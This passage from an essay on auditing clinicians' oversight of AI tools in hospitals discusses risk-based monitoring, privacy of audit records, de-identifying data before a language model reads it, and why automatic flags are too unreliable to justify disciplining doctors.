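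Angioni and Di Bello recommend monitoring uncertain decisions with serious consequences more closely than administrative uses. Emergency discharges like Dr. Farah's would justify more questions than AI-written appointment letters. If clinicians start to skip the questions or give the same answer every time, the hospital should ask less often before it trusts the results.

The audit also creates a detailed record of how named employees work, linked to their patients' illnesses. Auditors need both the access log and the clinical record, but department heads usually need only the totals. If the hospital logs access to the audit files, as it does for patients' data, it can check who has read a clinician's answers. *Provenance vs Audit it is not* notes that even opening an AuditEvent creates another one.

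Privacy also matters if the hospital uses a language model to select cases. Chen and colleagues removed identifying details from the Chinese records on a local workstation before any model received them, and ran the model that judged the decisions on their own equipment. A hospital could do the same, and could also keep the long-term link between a decision and its outcome in a separate file that uses codes instead of names. It could delete the detailed screen logs sooner than that file if the law allows.

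The most damaging misuse would be to discipline clinicians on the basis of automatic flags. At the 90% specificity used above, a doctor who makes 20 appropriate revisions has an 88% chance of receiving at least one flag, if false alarms are independent. A hospital that investigated every flagged doctor would soon investigate nearly everyone. Doctors would also learn to avoid flags by opening the expected pages without reading them.

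Angioni and Di Bello want hospitals to use the results to improve software, workflow and training, not to punish staff. A hospital should still act if it suspects that a clinician is endangering patients, but it needs a separate review in which she can respond, because the audit's flags are too unreliable to decide the matter. For most findings, changing the system will protect more patients than disciplining clinicians. In Dr. Farah's department, the hospital could stop the tool from describing patients as suitable for discharge while a troponin result is pending. It could justify that change even if it never established when she saw the second result.
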